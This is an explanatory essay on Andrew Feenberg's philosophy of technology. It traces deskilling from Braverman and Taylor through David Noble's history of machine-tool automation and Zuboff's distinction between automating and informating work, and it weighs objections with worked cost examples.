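# Andrew Feenberg on Automation, Deskilling and Computers at Work

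## What is deskilling, and what did Feenberg take from Braverman?

Deskilling means redesigning work so that it requires less knowledge and judgment from the worker. A machinist who used to choose the lathe's speed but now follows settings sent from an office has a deskilled job, even if the pay and the product stay the same. Since the 1970s, scholars have argued about how often employers do this and why. Their field, labor process theory, studies how employers control work and how workers respond. The labor process is how a firm carries out its work, including who plans it, who does it and with what machines.

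The philosopher Andrew Feenberg brought this debate into the study of technology. He was a student of Herbert Marcuse, a member of the Frankfurt School of social critics, who saw the technical reasoning of industrial society as a form of domination. In *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), Feenberg blamed the degradation of work on the undemocratic values that govern the development of technology, and argued that people could design machines according to other values. *Transforming Technology* (2002), a heavily revised edition of the book, has a new chapter on online education. In its preface, Feenberg concedes that radical change had been easier to argue for ten years earlier.

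### Braverman on pins, lathes and planning offices

Feenberg's main source on deskilling is Harry Braverman, who trained as a coppersmith in a Brooklyn shipyard, worked in steel fabrication and ended his career running Monthly Review Press, a socialist publishing house. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974) started from a contradiction he kept finding in books about occupations. Writers said that modern work required ever more education, but often the same writers said it had been broken down into petty operations that bored workers.

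In Braverman's explanation, an employer buys a worker's capacity to work for a certain number of hours. How much work the worker does in those hours is not settled in advance, so the employer wants control of the work. For Braverman, management exists to solve this problem.

One solution is to divide the job. Adam Smith had praised the division of labor in pin-making because it made workers more dexterous, saved the time they lost between tasks and encouraged the invention of machines. Braverman grants most of this, but points out that a tinsmith with a large order for funnels can get much of the benefit while still doing every step alone, by marking out all the pieces, then cutting them all, then rolling them all. He explains why employers give each step permanently to a different person by citing the English mathematician Charles Babbage, who observed in 1832 that an employer who divides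 a job can buy exactly the skill that each part needs.

Invented numbers make the principle plain. Suppose a job takes ten hours. Two of them need a worker who earns 40 an hour, and someone who earns 15 an hour can do the other eight. A single worker doing the whole job must be able to do the hardest part, so the employer pays the higher rate throughout:

- undivided: 10 × 40 = 400
- divided: (2 × 40) + (8 × 15) = 200

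The second case saves 200, the number of easy hours multiplied by the gap in wages (8 × 25), though nobody works any faster. Dividing the work also changes who is employed. Five such jobs would occupy five skilled workers for ten hours each if undivided, but only one skilled worker and four lower-paid ones if divided.

Babbage's own figures for pins were similar: hiring only all-round craftsmen would have more than doubled the labor cost, even if they worked at the same speed. Braverman also describes American meatpacking, where the work on a carcass was divided into more than thirty specialties at twenty rates of pay, from 16 to 50 cents an hour. The men paid 50 cents only cut the most delicate parts of the hide or split the backbone.

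The engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor went further and sought the machinists' knowledge itself. Starting in 1880 at the Midvale Steel Company, he spent twenty-six years on metal-cutting experiments. He isolated twelve variables that a machinist had to judge, such as the depth of the cut and the shape of the tool, and ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests. He put the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step, and machinists then had to follow instructions derived from it.

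Braverman extracts three principles from Taylor's writings. First, managers collect what workers know and turn it into rules. Second, they move the planning into an office of their own ("All possible brain work should be removed from the shop," Taylor wrote). Third, they use their monopoly of this knowledge to prescribe each task in advance, including its method and allotted time. Braverman thinks the second principle, which he calls the separation of conception from execution, is the decisive one. Before a congressional committee, at least, Taylor defended it by saying that many workers had the brains to develop a science of their work but lacked the time and money. He had no doubt that bricklayers had hit on his colleague Frank Gilbreth's improved methods many times in the past 4,000 years.

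Braverman never used the word "deskilling", as John Bellamy Foster points out in the introduction to the 1998 edition. He claimed that skill polarizes, with engineers and managers gaining scientific knowledge while the mass of workers lose understanding. He did not claim that the average level of skill in society must fall.

### What Feenberg adds

Feenberg makes surprisingly little direct use of this. Braverman gets a paragraph in the introduction and about two pages of the second chapter, where Feenberg introduces his famous book with a reservation, "Whatever its flaws", and then turns to the political climate in which Braverman wrote. Feenberg doesn't mention pins or slide rules. He mainly takes from Braverman a way of reading Marx.

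Feenberg argues, with Braverman's help, that Marx's *Capital* contains two critiques. One is a property theory, an economic analysis of who owns the means of production and who gets the surplus. The other is a labor process theory, a sociology of how capitalist firms organize work. Feenberg was replying to the sociologist Daniel Bell, who had argued that the older Marx lost interest in alienation, the worker's loss of control over the work and its product, and cared only about exploitation, the employer's taking of the surplus that workers produce. If property were the only problem, a change of owner and some health and safety rules would solve it, and orthodox Marxists long believed something close to this. In a later restatement of his position, *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg observes that the Soviet Union adopted Western machines and management methods along with their systems of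 control, so factories stayed much the same under their new owner.

Feenberg accepts that employers deskill work to cut labor costs, but he also treats deskilling as political because it affects who holds power. A craftsman knows the trade himself. Once that knowledge is built into machinery and plans that belong to the employer, each worker sees only a fragment of production, and the whole appears to come from management, which alone can put the fragments together. Workers who don't understand production as a whole can't run it, so they depend on those who do. This dependence gives management what Feenberg calls operational autonomy, the freedom to choose procedures and machines, including ones that preserve its own control. Those choices can make workers even more dependent on management.

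Control gives managers a reason to divide work even when Babbage's saving on wages disappears. If the cheaper worker's wage in the invented job rises from 15 to 40, both methods cost 400. A manager who cared only about the wage bill would then have no reason to prefer either method, but one who cared about control would still prefer the divided job, because no one on the shop floor could do the whole of it.

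In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg explains operational autonomy by the position managers occupy, so his account does not require them to be malicious. A capitalist firm has no built-in obligation to its workers or neighbors, so shareholders and boards leave managers alone as long as they meet their financial targets. He finds the same pattern in schools, where administrators with test scores and rankings can do without teachers' advice.

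Finally, Feenberg weakens a claim he takes from Marx. Marx thought that modern industry needed versatile workers because its methods kept changing, while capitalism needed docile ones tied to narrow tasks. He called this an absolute contradiction and wrote that modern industry "compels society, under penalty of death" to replace the crippled specialist with a fully developed individual. Feenberg remarks that a century of industrial progress under the old division of labor has made this less convincing. He proposes the weaker claim that modern industry *permits* the change. If employers divided labor as they did partly to control people with no stake in the firm, then a society without that problem of control could divide it differently, though nothing guarantees that it will.

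A claim about what is possible is much easier to defend than a prediction, because it can be true even if skill does not fall everywhere and capitalism is not undermined by its own methods. But Feenberg's criticism of present-day industry depends on a stronger claim, that management's control tends to produce machines and jobs that leave workers' abilities unused. The objections to Braverman affect these two claims very differently.

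### The objections to Braverman

The sociologist Michael Burawoy complained that Braverman had left the workers out. In *Between Marxist Orthodoxy and Critical Theory*, he argued that employers cannot extract effort by planning alone, because workers must also consent to the work at some minimal level, and the social world they build on the shop floor leads them to cooperate or resist. Braverman deliberately set this subjective side aside, which Burawoy thought reduced resistance to mere friction. Braverman's account also assumes that employers see separating planning from doing as in their interest, that they have the power to impose it, and that it serves them. Burawoy doubted all three assumptions, and employers have sometimes found that taking skill away caused more trouble than it was worth.

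Feenberg's weaker claim survives this criticism and even gains support from it. If struggle shapes the labor process, that process could have developed differently. Burawoy suggests that British workers kept more control over the shop floor than American workers because they had unions before mechanization, while American industry mechanized first. He proposes this as a line of research and gives no figures, but Feenberg's argument needs this sort of variation. Feenberg also warns against overrating the coherence of capitalist strategy and underrating resistance, and he uses the term "margin of maneuver" for the discretion that subordinates keep within a system designed by others. Burawoy's argument does weaken Feenberg's account of dependence. Feenberg calls workers' inability to understand production the "secure foundation" of the employer's power, but that foundation is less secure if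 managers also rely on consent and on know-how that never reached the planning office.

Feenberg does agree with Burawoy's criticism of how Braverman saw machines. Braverman mostly treated them as neutral. He noted that a single machine now makes pins from start to finish, and thought that a group of workers could take over such a machine as it stands and share the work of operating, repairing and improving it. Burawoy countered with Marcuse's view that socialism would need its own technology. Feenberg likewise wants both the design of machines and the management to change.

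The evidence raises a more serious objection. In *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, Adler (1990) took the passage about the fully developed individual that Feenberg softens and read it as a forecast that capitalism itself would raise skills over the long run, with deskilling only local and temporary. Adler cited a review of statistical studies by the sociologist Kenneth Spenner, which found that the skill content of occupations had held steady or risen slightly, while the workforce had moved toward more skilled occupations. Adler also applied one set of skill scores, from 1950, to the American workforce of 1900 and of 1970, and found that the average requirement rose from the equivalent of 10.3 years of schooling to 11.2. Among 170 people in a 1967 survey who had kept the same job for five years and seen their machines change, 53 percent said that the work now took more skill and 7 percent said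 less.

This evidence is not conclusive. Fixed scores cannot show that a clerk's job has become simpler, so Adler relies on Spenner's review for that kind of change. He also admits that the survey probably makes automation's effect on skill look better than it is, since employers tend to replace the holders of deskilled jobs, who then drop out of the sample. A collection of 197 case studies that he cites had mixed results. But anyone who thinks that capitalism steadily lowers the general level of skill has to explain these numbers, and I know of no good way to do that from Braverman's text alone.

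Braverman's defenders answer that he never made that claim. Foster replies to such critics that the issue is polarization, which a rising average can conceal. He cites a study by Erik Olin Wright and Joachim Singelmann, which found that American jobs with little control over the work multiplied in the 1960s, while jobs with a good deal of autonomy declined. The study measures control, whereas Adler's figures measure skill, and a job may require more schooling yet leave the worker less to decide. Feenberg's concept of operational autonomy concerns who decides, so Adler's averages do not refute it. They do count against his description, in *Critical Constructivism*, of the deskilling of the workforce as a "convincing explanation" of authoritarian industry.

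Adler's evidence is compatible with the claim that industry permits skilled work, and if anything supports it. But Adler's account is awkward for Feenberg, because it holds that capitalism was already moving toward skilled work without any transfer of power to workers.

In *A Labour Process to Nowhere*, Cohen made the Marxist objection that the debate had centered on control when it should have centered on exploitation. In this view, employers seek profit, and control matters to them only as far as it serves profit. Feenberg can accept this as an account of why employers deskill, since he says they do it to save on labor. The objection is stronger against the idea that managers choose machines to protect their own position. To support that idea, one would want evidence that they do so even at some cost to the firm.

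### Fifty years on

Fifty years after Braverman's book was published, scholars still disagreed about him, though less about whether deskilling happens than about how to treat his work. Mainstream historians of capitalism had ignored the book and many sociologists of labor had dismissed it, according to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025). But it was widely cited in the social sciences, where Foster counted around 500 citations for 1976 to 1980 and nearly as many for 1992 to 1996.

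The retrospective *Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2024) credits Braverman's book with founding a field that had grown again in the past decade, but concludes that global capital and labor have changed too much for the field to return to the book rather than move forward from it. The editors of a special issue of *New Proposals* (2026) want to stay closer to the original. They object to colleagues who would treat labor process theory as a neutral "normal science", and value the book as a tool for workers' struggles. Kuang, Li and Xie, in *The Classic Transcending Borders and Ages*, hold that Braverman's views have stood the test of time. Their article appeared in *Monthly Review*, whose press he once directed.

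Feenberg's weaker claim is about how machines are designed, so it does not depend on who wins that argument. He argues in *Transforming Technology* that engineers could equip a factory with machines that draw on workers' skill or with machines that do away with it, and that either design could be highly efficient. Adler doubts that the wish to control workers has shaped the design of machines as much as engineering opportunity has, and he extends that doubt to David Noble's history of automated machine tools. To answer him, Feenberg needs cases in which engineers had a workable design that used workers' skill and managers chose one that did away with it.

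## How can a machine's design remove or preserve skill?

In *Transforming Technology*, Feenberg sorts Marx's complaints about machinery into three critiques. The product critique concerns what owners use machines to make. The process critique concerns the conditions in which workers use them, such as long hours, a punishing pace or missing safety equipment. The design critique is that makers shaped the machines themselves partly to keep workers under control.

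Most of Marx's followers criticized only products and working conditions. The German socialist Karl Kautsky promised workers shorter hours but no change in the work, and August Bebel looked forward to automatic stone breaking and artificial food. Only in the design critique is deskilling an engineering choice. Feenberg finds this critique in Marx's remark that one could write a history of the inventions that gave capital "weapons against the revolts of the working class". Marx never developed the idea, so Feenberg takes his main modern example from the historian David Noble.

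### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. In the 1940s skilled machinists still guided most of them by hand. In *Forces of Production*, a history first published in 1984, Noble (2011) describes two ways to automate them for shops that often change which part they make.

Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated record/playback in 1947. A machinist could read the blueprint and cut the first part in the usual way while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. When someone played the tape back, the machine repeated the cuts to within a thousandth of an inch. The recording included adjustments a machinist makes without thinking, such as compensating for a worn tool.

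Numerical control, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed with Air Force money, started from a drawing of the part. A programmer in an office imagined each operation, calculated the path of the cutter's center, broke it into short straight lines and converted these into binary numbers on a tape. Nobody had to cut a part first, but the method required so much arithmetic that a complex part could take weeks to program. MIT's economic studies found that on some jobs the expense of programming canceled the savings from automatic cutting. A group under the mathematician Douglas Ross then wrote a programming language, APT, to reduce the work. Ross later admitted that "we knew nothing about programming parts". APT needed the largest computers available and, at first, professional mathematicians to use it.

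Record/playback lost. General Electric made no effort to push it after 1949, when the company accepted a multimillion-dollar order for numerical control equipment.

Noble links this outcome to the company's labor troubles. In January 1946, fifteen thousand union members in Schenectady went on strike, and two months later the company gave in and raised pay by 18.5 cents an hour. Quarrels over piece rates and speed-ups continued for years. Earl Troup, who worked on industrial applications at General Electric, recalled the objection that with record/playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist", including control of its speed and output. His colleague John Dutcher remembered managers from Bethlehem Steel complaining that the men who ground steel rolls would finish only, say, eight a day, whatever the circumstances. The managers wanted an automatic machine so that they could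 control output themselves.

Record/playback "facilitated the work of skilled operators", as Feenberg writes, but only for the few who would have made the tapes. The engineers hoped that lower-paid, less skilled people could run the machines afterward, and Holmes's boss called the system a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists". Kurt Vonnegut, then a publicist at the company, based his gloomy novel *Player Piano* on it. Both designs would have reduced the amount of skill on the shop floor, but they would have left the remaining skill with different people.

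Noble cites Erik Christenson, a consultant to the Trades Union Congress, who studied automatic systems in Britain in 1968 and found six record/playback machines in use. He also found that machinists had kept control of the process, and their old pay scale, only in shops that used record/playback or some other manual method of programming.

### Did the better machine lose?

Customers had real technical objections to record/playback. The motors always positioned the tool with some error, and the system used them in both recording and playback, so the errors accumulated. A tape could also hold only what a person could do by hand, while the Air Force wanted aircraft parts that required control of five axes at once. Noble answers that machinists were capable of more than 90 percent of metalworking jobs, and that the engineers had ideas for fixing several faults but no money to carry them out.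 Eric Leaver, a Canadian inventor who did not have General Electric's workforce to discipline, built a very similar system in the same year. He had considered punched tape and rejected it as too expensive and complex.

So record/playback seems workable for ordinary parts but poorly suited to the most complex aircraft parts. This provides about half the support Feenberg needs against Adler, who doubts that the wish for control has done much to shape machines. Feenberg also takes from Noble the claim that managers preferred numerical control despite "significant economic liabilities", but the Air Force bore much of the cost. The military spent $62 million on development alone, according to notes on Noble's essay *Social Choice in Machine Design*. A manager who accepts a subsidized machine that is also expected to increase control may give up very little profit to get that control.

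*David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, recounts how the labor historian David Brody attacked Noble's book in *Science*, partly because of a gap between what the military wanted and what corporate industry wanted. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but thought that Noble had neglected economic explanations of innovation. Noble's evidence about motives also comes largely from General Electric engineers, some of whom were looking back about thirty years. They had been trying to sell the equipment, so they knew the buyers' reasons at second hand. Their testimony makes it likely that the wish for control counted against record/playback, but it can't show that record/playback would have won without the Air Force.

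### How neutral parts make a biased machine

Noble attributes the managers' preference to a "management ideology", a compulsion toward total control. Feenberg finds this unsatisfactory because it suggests that managers with socialist opinions would have stayed with record/playback. He thinks the bias was in the managers' idea of a good machine, and that socialist managers with the same understanding of the technical issues would have made the same choice and often did.

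The Air Force, for example, specified programs that one plant could send to another by wire in an emergency, and control of up to five axes. Anyone who accepts those requirements will judge record/playback to be worse engineering, whatever they think of unions. One machinery engineer who saw the system said he wanted the machine to do "what I tell it, not what I do".

Feenberg explains how such a preference gets into hardware by starting with what he calls technical elements, the basic principles of technology such as the spring, the lever and the electric circuit. These are relatively neutral between managers and workers, much as words are neutral between the sentences people make from them. In an example from Noble, General Electric went on selling a magnetic tape control for lathes and milling machines, and its manual at first described two ways to make a tape, either at the machine in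 "record mode" or elsewhere on a computer. The company soon dropped that section, and although the equipment could still record, the same parts now made up a numerical control system in practice.

The technical code is the rule by which engineers combine the elements. Feenberg compares it with a traffic code, which separates permitted from forbidden driving for the sake of safety, and with the unwritten but universally understood prestige of car brands. Engineers who follow the technical code of capitalism choose designs that preserve management's operational autonomy and call them efficient. Feenberg's standard example is the assembly line. Its designers assumed that workers who own no part of the firm do not care how well it does, so they built discipline into the equipment. He suggests that people might not see the assembly line as an advance in an economy of cooperatives whose members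 disciplined themselves.

Feenberg calls the result formal bias. It can arise when everyone faces the same standard in circumstances that favor some of them, whereas people usually think of bias as prejudice, which applies different standards to different groups. For example, a culturally slanted test remains slanted even if a computer grades it with perfect consistency. For Feenberg, the unfairness comes from "the prejudicial choice of the time, place, and manner" in which someone introduces a system of relatively neutral parts. He also says critics must show that the unequal outcome is no accident and that it reproduces a relationship of domination.

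If managers who are fighting a union over output install punched tape and move the programming to an office, the machinists lose much of their influence over the pace of work, even though the tape seems neutral by this account.

### Was it really free of prejudice?

Graeme Kirkpatrick, a sociologist sympathetic to Feenberg's project, doubts that formal bias is as distinct from prejudice as this account requires. *Technical politics* (Kirkpatrick, 2020) examines a later version of the theory that divides formal bias into two kinds. Implementation bias depends on the setting, so the same device could be fair somewhere else. Constitutive bias is part of the design itself, as with a production line that would deskill workers in any imaginable workplace. Constitutive bias then differs from ordinary prejudice only in the designer's intention, because the designer must have wanted efficiency and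 felt no hostility to anyone.

Kirkpatrick describes cases that are awkward for the theory of formal bias, which focuses on operational autonomy. Marx wrote about machines that capitalists wanted partly out of fear of their workers. In Cynthia Cockburn's history of printing, unions and managers agreed to keep some machinery needlessly heavy. This reserved the better-paid work for men, because the rules barred women from machines above a certain weight. More recently, a device called the "mosquito" has been used to drive teenagers away from shops with a sound that adults cannot hear. It does not fit the theory well because it restricts one group without giving managers much new power.

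Noble's history includes another awkward case for Feenberg, because the managers at Bethlehem Steel wanted to break the limits that their workers had set on output. But Feenberg has a reasonable reply, since he wrote that formal bias "implies no necessary feeling of prejudice", which allows for such a feeling without requiring it. One manager might buy a machine to weaken the machinists, and another might buy it ten years later because every supplier sells it. If both managers put the programming in an office, their machinists are equally badly off.

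This reply saves the idea of formal bias but not everything Feenberg says about it. In *Critical Constructivism*, he holds that the social cause behind technical choices is "neither ideology nor interest" but reasoning that is both rational and biased by the conditions of control, but at Bethlehem interest was plainly part of the cause.

### Who programs the machine?

Machinists who remained in automated shops kept some discretion. This is an example of margin of maneuver, an idea Feenberg develops from the French theorist Michel de Certeau. Certeau distinguished the strategies of institutions, which can plan from a secure position, from the tactics of people who have to act within somebody else's plan. Workers use their margin to control the pace of work, protect colleagues or improve a method without permission. Some use the firm's tools and materials to make things for themselves, a practice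 the French call *la perruque*.

Feenberg argues that management cannot eliminate this freedom through planning, because every plan is less detailed than the work and machines behave in ways their designers did not foresee. The engineers behind both kinds of automatic machine tool mostly expected operators only to load and unload. As Noble points out, they had not allowed for worn tools, temperature changes or irregular pieces of metal, which somebody at the machine had to deal with. Feenberg does not predict who gains from such improvisation. A strong management can absorb it, but one that has to compromise for years may gradually lose control of the process.

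B. Kuttner, who ran a computer tool and die company in Michigan, thought numerical control had left machinists in charge. In a December 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that he had never seen the change to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist controlling it. He said about 90 percent of the machines were in job shops, mostly tiny firms that make small batches of varied parts, where the machinist also worked out how to remove the metal. He conceded that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting. The journalist James Fallows disputed the 90 percent, citing a 1983 survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of the equipment. But he too thought Noble had overstated the deskilling.

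Kuttner was in the business, and neither man's figures show who wrote the programs. Still, other researchers also took variation between workplaces seriously. In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), Maryellen Kelley asked how workplaces that let blue-collar workers program differ from those that do not. The US Office of Technology Assessment wrote in its report *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* that improvement in work depended partly on whether firms applied the technology in ways that gave workers variety and decisions to make.

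This variation is a problem for the design critique. If two shops use the same machine, and one has its machinists program it while the other takes programming away from them, the difference comes from how the firms organize work. Feenberg can answer that design still affects how much each arrangement costs. Most machinists and small shops could not use a programming language that required mathematicians and very large computers. The inventor Albert Thomas, whose work Noble also describes, designed a tape maker for small machine shops that needed only a few key points of a part and could produce a tape in thirty minutes, but it never reached commercial use. If such a device had been on the market, a firm could have left programming on the shop floor at much less expense.

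In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg responds to the claim that newer machines are no longer designed mainly to deskill workers. He says his argument concerns a general pattern of development that centralizes power in a managerial elite. This reply protects his theory of power, but it means the theory no longer predicts much about skill.

### Can a design keep skill at no cost?

Feenberg's strongest claim is that engineers could build workers' skill into the way machines function without losing productive efficiency. He bases it on concretization, an idea from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. In an early, "abstract" design, each part has one job. As engineers improve the device, they make single parts do several jobs. The surfaces that cool an engine, for example, can also strengthen its case. The most advanced designs also use their surroundings, like a house whose angle and windows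 let the sun heat it.

The craftsman who uses a traditional tool is the most important part of its surroundings. Feenberg argues that engineers can also design modern machines to suit an intelligent, skilled operator, although these machines depend less on their operators than traditional tools do. He contrasts this approach with fixes that firms add afterward, like the catalytic converter on a car. Such fixes raise costs and make it seem that society must choose between efficiency and its other values.

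Record/playback fits the idea fairly well, though Feenberg does not describe it this way. The machinist made the first part and the program in one operation, whereas a numerical control programmer had to write the program and then test it on the machine. But this also limited the system to movements a machinist could make, so the efficiency of such a design depends on the job.

In an invented example, a recorded tape costs 200 to prepare and each part then costs 12, while a calculated tape costs 2,000 and each part costs 10. Both methods cost 11,000 for a run of 900 parts. Record/playback is cheaper for shorter runs and numerical control for longer ones. If the machinists who make the recorded tapes use their position to win higher pay, raising the cost of a tape to 1,000, the break-even point drops to 500 parts.

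The analogy with Simondon's examples becomes strained here because skilled workers, unlike an engine case, can bargain for higher wages. A firm may reject a machine that depends on them for that reason, even if it produces just as much per hour. Feenberg could reply that counting workers' bargaining power as an inefficiency is the sort of judgment that the technical code encourages. That reply is fair if efficiency means output for a given amount of labor and material, but it would not persuade a manager who has to pay the wages.

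Feenberg says that efficiency will not suffer "so long as" engineers meet workers' demands through further concretization. But concretization already means finding a design that reconciles several requirements, so the claim is nearly true by definition. Its importance depends on how often engineers can find such a design, and Feenberg accepts that they have no purely technical imperative to look for one.

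Adler (1987), in *Automation and skill*, offers some support, concluding from a review of research in several countries that effective automation generally seems to enhance workers' skills rather than replace them. If so, firms that remove skill may often be wasting their equipment. Feenberg's own evidence that machines can be adapted to skilled operators comes mainly from Larry Hirschhorn and Shoshana Zuboff, who studied what happened when computers took over the controls.

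## What is the difference between automating and informating work?

A computer that controls a machine usually also records what the machine is doing. The social scientist Shoshana Zuboff based *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) on this double function. She calls it "automating" when firms use computers to replace human effort and skill, and "informating" when the computers also make work visible as information.

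Zuboff studied eight workplaces that had recently computerized their work. *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a review in Management Today (1988), lists three pulp mills, a telephone company that repaired switching systems remotely, an office that handled dental insurance claims, another that handled stock and bond transfers, the Brazilian offices of a multinational bank, and a drug company with a computer conferencing network. The research took five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Zuboff wanted to know how people experienced the change, so she relied heavily on what they told her and built her theory from the cases.

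### From the pulp to the screen

Pulp mill operators used to judge the process by walking the floor and feeling or smelling the pulp. Zuboff calls such abilities action-centered skills. Workers learned them by watching and doing, and few could have explained them. After computerization, the same operators sat in a control room in front of screens full of numbers.

At first many operators did not trust the screens. They weren't sure what the symbols stood for, or whether pressing a button had done anything. An engineer explained that an operator who saw a dash on the screen had to relate it to a "25 foot square by 24 foot high room full of pulp". Some operators used closed-circuit television to watch the floors they had once walked.

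Zuboff calls what operators now needed intellective skill, a combination of abstraction, explicit inference and procedural reasoning. An operator might have to work out from a rising temperature and a falling flow that a pipe he could not see was blocked. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, collects passages that show this skill developing in stages. Operators first learned which object each number referred to. Many then began to look for trends and causes, which do not correspond to any single object in the mill. Zuboff expected that this reasoning would itself become tacit with practice and free their attention for improving the process.

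At one mill, operators used the system to replace their guesses about the cost of the process with hard figures, which they couldn't have worked out from the feel of the pulp. But at the most advanced mill, Management Today notes, operators lost concentration so badly that managers told them to write out logs by hand, although everyone knew the computer made the logs unnecessary. Some operators ignored the data.

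Clerks fared worse. Zuboff reports that automation raised productivity by 105 percent in one case, but the clerks she interviewed needed less judgment than before and complained of physical suffering and isolation. Although their work had also become information on a screen, it had not become more intellectually demanding, which she attributes to managers and designers choosing to emphasize automation.

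### Why managers held back

Managers had good reason to be nervous about operators who understood the data. Since Taylor's time, their authority had rested partly on knowing things that workers did not, and an operator with the right computer display could now know more than his supervisor. Kirkus Reviews (1988) singled out first-line managers as the people computers threatened to make almost redundant. One worker told Zuboff that managers had the bigger problem with job security because, unlike the workers, they had no union.

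Zuboff also found that firms often approved spending on new technology only if it would replace labor, so proposals to make workers more knowledgeable had little chance of approval.

Managers could use the same data that operators could learn from to monitor the operators. Zuboff compared the result to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which guards could watch every inmate without being seen. At one mill, a system that gave managers an overview of operators' performance prevented arbitrary punishments, and one worker she quotes liked the foreman's "invisible presence" because it meant not having to deal with him. More often, people felt exposed. Foremen who didn't trust their managers to read the figures correctly preferred to manipulate them, so surveillance could make the data less reliable.

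The Los Angeles Times reviewer took Zuboff to predict surveillance in the short term and participation in the long term, as companies discovered that involving employees was more efficient. The prediction about participation depends on how much firms gain from operators who can think about the process.

### The argument from breakdowns

Larry Hirschhorn had already given a reason to expect them to gain a great deal. According to Feenberg, Hirschhorn argued in *Beyond Mechanization* (1984) that older machines were rigid because gears and cams controlled them from inside. Electronic controls are separate from the machines they govern, so a firm can change what a machine does without rebuilding it. The operator then mostly receives and interprets information.

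Engineers hoped that such systems would eventually regulate themselves, a hope Hirschhorn called "wistful utopianism". Designers can plan for the failures they foresee, but parts wear out, materials vary, operators make mistakes, and the firm changes its production system. These combine to produce failures nobody planned for. Someone has to deal with them, and Hirschhorn called this second-order work "the management of novelty". He observed it among operators at an automated pulp factory, whose jobs required more of it as the process became more continuous.

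He concluded that engineers who try to build a perfect machine simplify the operator's job until the operator is useless in an emergency. He wanted them to expect failure instead, and to let the division of tasks between operator and computer shift according to what the operator needs to learn. According to Penguin Random House's description of *Beyond Mechanization*, workers would also become generalists who handle open-ended problems.

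The argument shows that somebody must be able to diagnose unexpected failures, but not that it must be the operator, since a firm could send for an engineer. Suppose that a stoppage costs 3,000 an hour, that an engineer takes two hours to arrive, and that training operators to fix the fault at once costs 60,000 a year. Each stoppage the operators fix saves 6,000, so the training pays for itself only if there are more than ten a year. With five a year, the firm would lose 30,000 by training them. More reliable machines therefore weaken the case for skilled operators, unless one of the rare failures would be a disaster.

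Firms have moved this kind of knowledge away from the shop floor. In *The Transformation of Work Revisited*, Vallas and Beck examined American manufacturing workplaces that had introduced new technology along with new management practices. The literature had led them to expect flexibility, but they found more standardization, with discretion passing from people with craft knowledge to those with engineering knowledge. Second-order work may well have increased in those plants, but more of it went to engineers. Firms can choose otherwise, as did the pulp and paper mills that Leppänen (2001) studied in *Improving the Mastery of Work and the Development of the Work Process*, which used systematic models of the work process to improve their employees' understanding of it.

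### Two meanings of "informating"

Zuboff and Feenberg use "informating" differently, which affects how far her research can support his argument. In her introduction, quoted at length in 0xacab's reader's notes, *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, Zuboff defines it by what the technology does. A computerized machine informates when it carries out a task and also "produces information" about it. By this definition, a checkout scanner informates even if the cashier never sees the sales figures. On her website, Zuboff likewise calls informating a "unique capacity" of information technology, and adds that it builds on automation and typically happens without anyone planning it.

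Feenberg defines informating as "the integration of workers and machines in a reskilled labor process", and calls it "a better way of automating". He applies the word to one use a firm can make of the information computers produce about work, rather than to the information itself. Zuboff partly invites this, because she also writes of an "informating strategy", in which managers redesign training and authority so that skill spreads through the organization. But she distinguishes that strategy from the technology's capacity to produce information.

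If managers at a mill use the data to watch operators and nobody is reskilled, the mill is informated by Zuboff's definition but not by Feenberg's. Because Feenberg makes reskilling part of the definition, research can't test whether informating raises skill. Whether firms do better by reskilling is still an open question.

Zuboff thought an informating strategy was most valuable where markets change quickly or where people don't yet fully understand the production process. She expected automating to be the most feasible course where a firm has little need to learn. This is a much weaker claim than "a better way of automating", and even this weaker claim has had little scrutiny. Burton-Jones looked at 186 articles in leading information systems journals that cite her book and classed 153 of the citations as cursory. He found it remarkable that researchers had never tested such a famous theory.

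### An ambivalent machine

Feenberg concludes from these studies that the computer is ambivalent. He means that computers can develop into quite different technologies depending on who steers their development, not only that people can use a given computer well or badly.

He puts this into two principles. According to the *conservation of hierarchy*, those in charge can generally preserve their position when new technology arrives. His example is computerized record-keeping, which increases surveillance. According to *democratic rationalization*, people can often use new technology to undermine the existing hierarchy. How far they succeed depends on how much discretion, or margin of maneuver, they have kept.

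Together the principles imply that computers don't have to lead to one kind of workplace. They can't be used to predict which kind will appear, because "generally" and "often" are compatible with almost any result. Feenberg has to rely on his account of power to make a prediction, and there he differs from his two sources. Both mainly blame the legacy of Taylorism, which suggests that managers and engineers could solve the problem by learning better methods. Feenberg remarks that neither blames capitalism, although their criticism of authoritarian management resembles Marx's. If managers withhold knowledge to keep control, showing them that withholding it is inefficient may not change much.

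Management Today objected more bluntly that Zuboff never considered that the ordinary pursuit of profit might have caused what she saw. This is overstated, since she wrote about how firms justify investment, but she did treat the outcome largely as a matter of managers' choices. She later told an interviewer, in Science Node's *Shoshana Zuboff*, that she had begun the research believing managers' choices could solve the problem, and had understood by the end that "without reckoning with capitalism we could not have the right discussion". In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (Zuboff, 2019) she wrote of the "primacy of economics over technology". That brings her closer to Feenberg on capitalism, though he gives the design of technology more weight than that phrase suggests.

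Feenberg's main example of the democratic possibility is the Digital Equipment Corporation, which made medium-sized computers designed to work in networks and had 125,000 employees in the mid-1980s. A corporate network connected its staff around the world. In 1986 its engineers wrote VAX Notes, a program for written group discussions, to help scattered project teams. The company declined to control what people discussed. The system grew to 15,000 conferences, including one for employees with multiple sclerosis and one in which executives reviewed restaurants. A leading design engineer and his coworkers started a conference on the philosopher Martin Heidegger because they had lost faith in their profession's assumptions about how people think.

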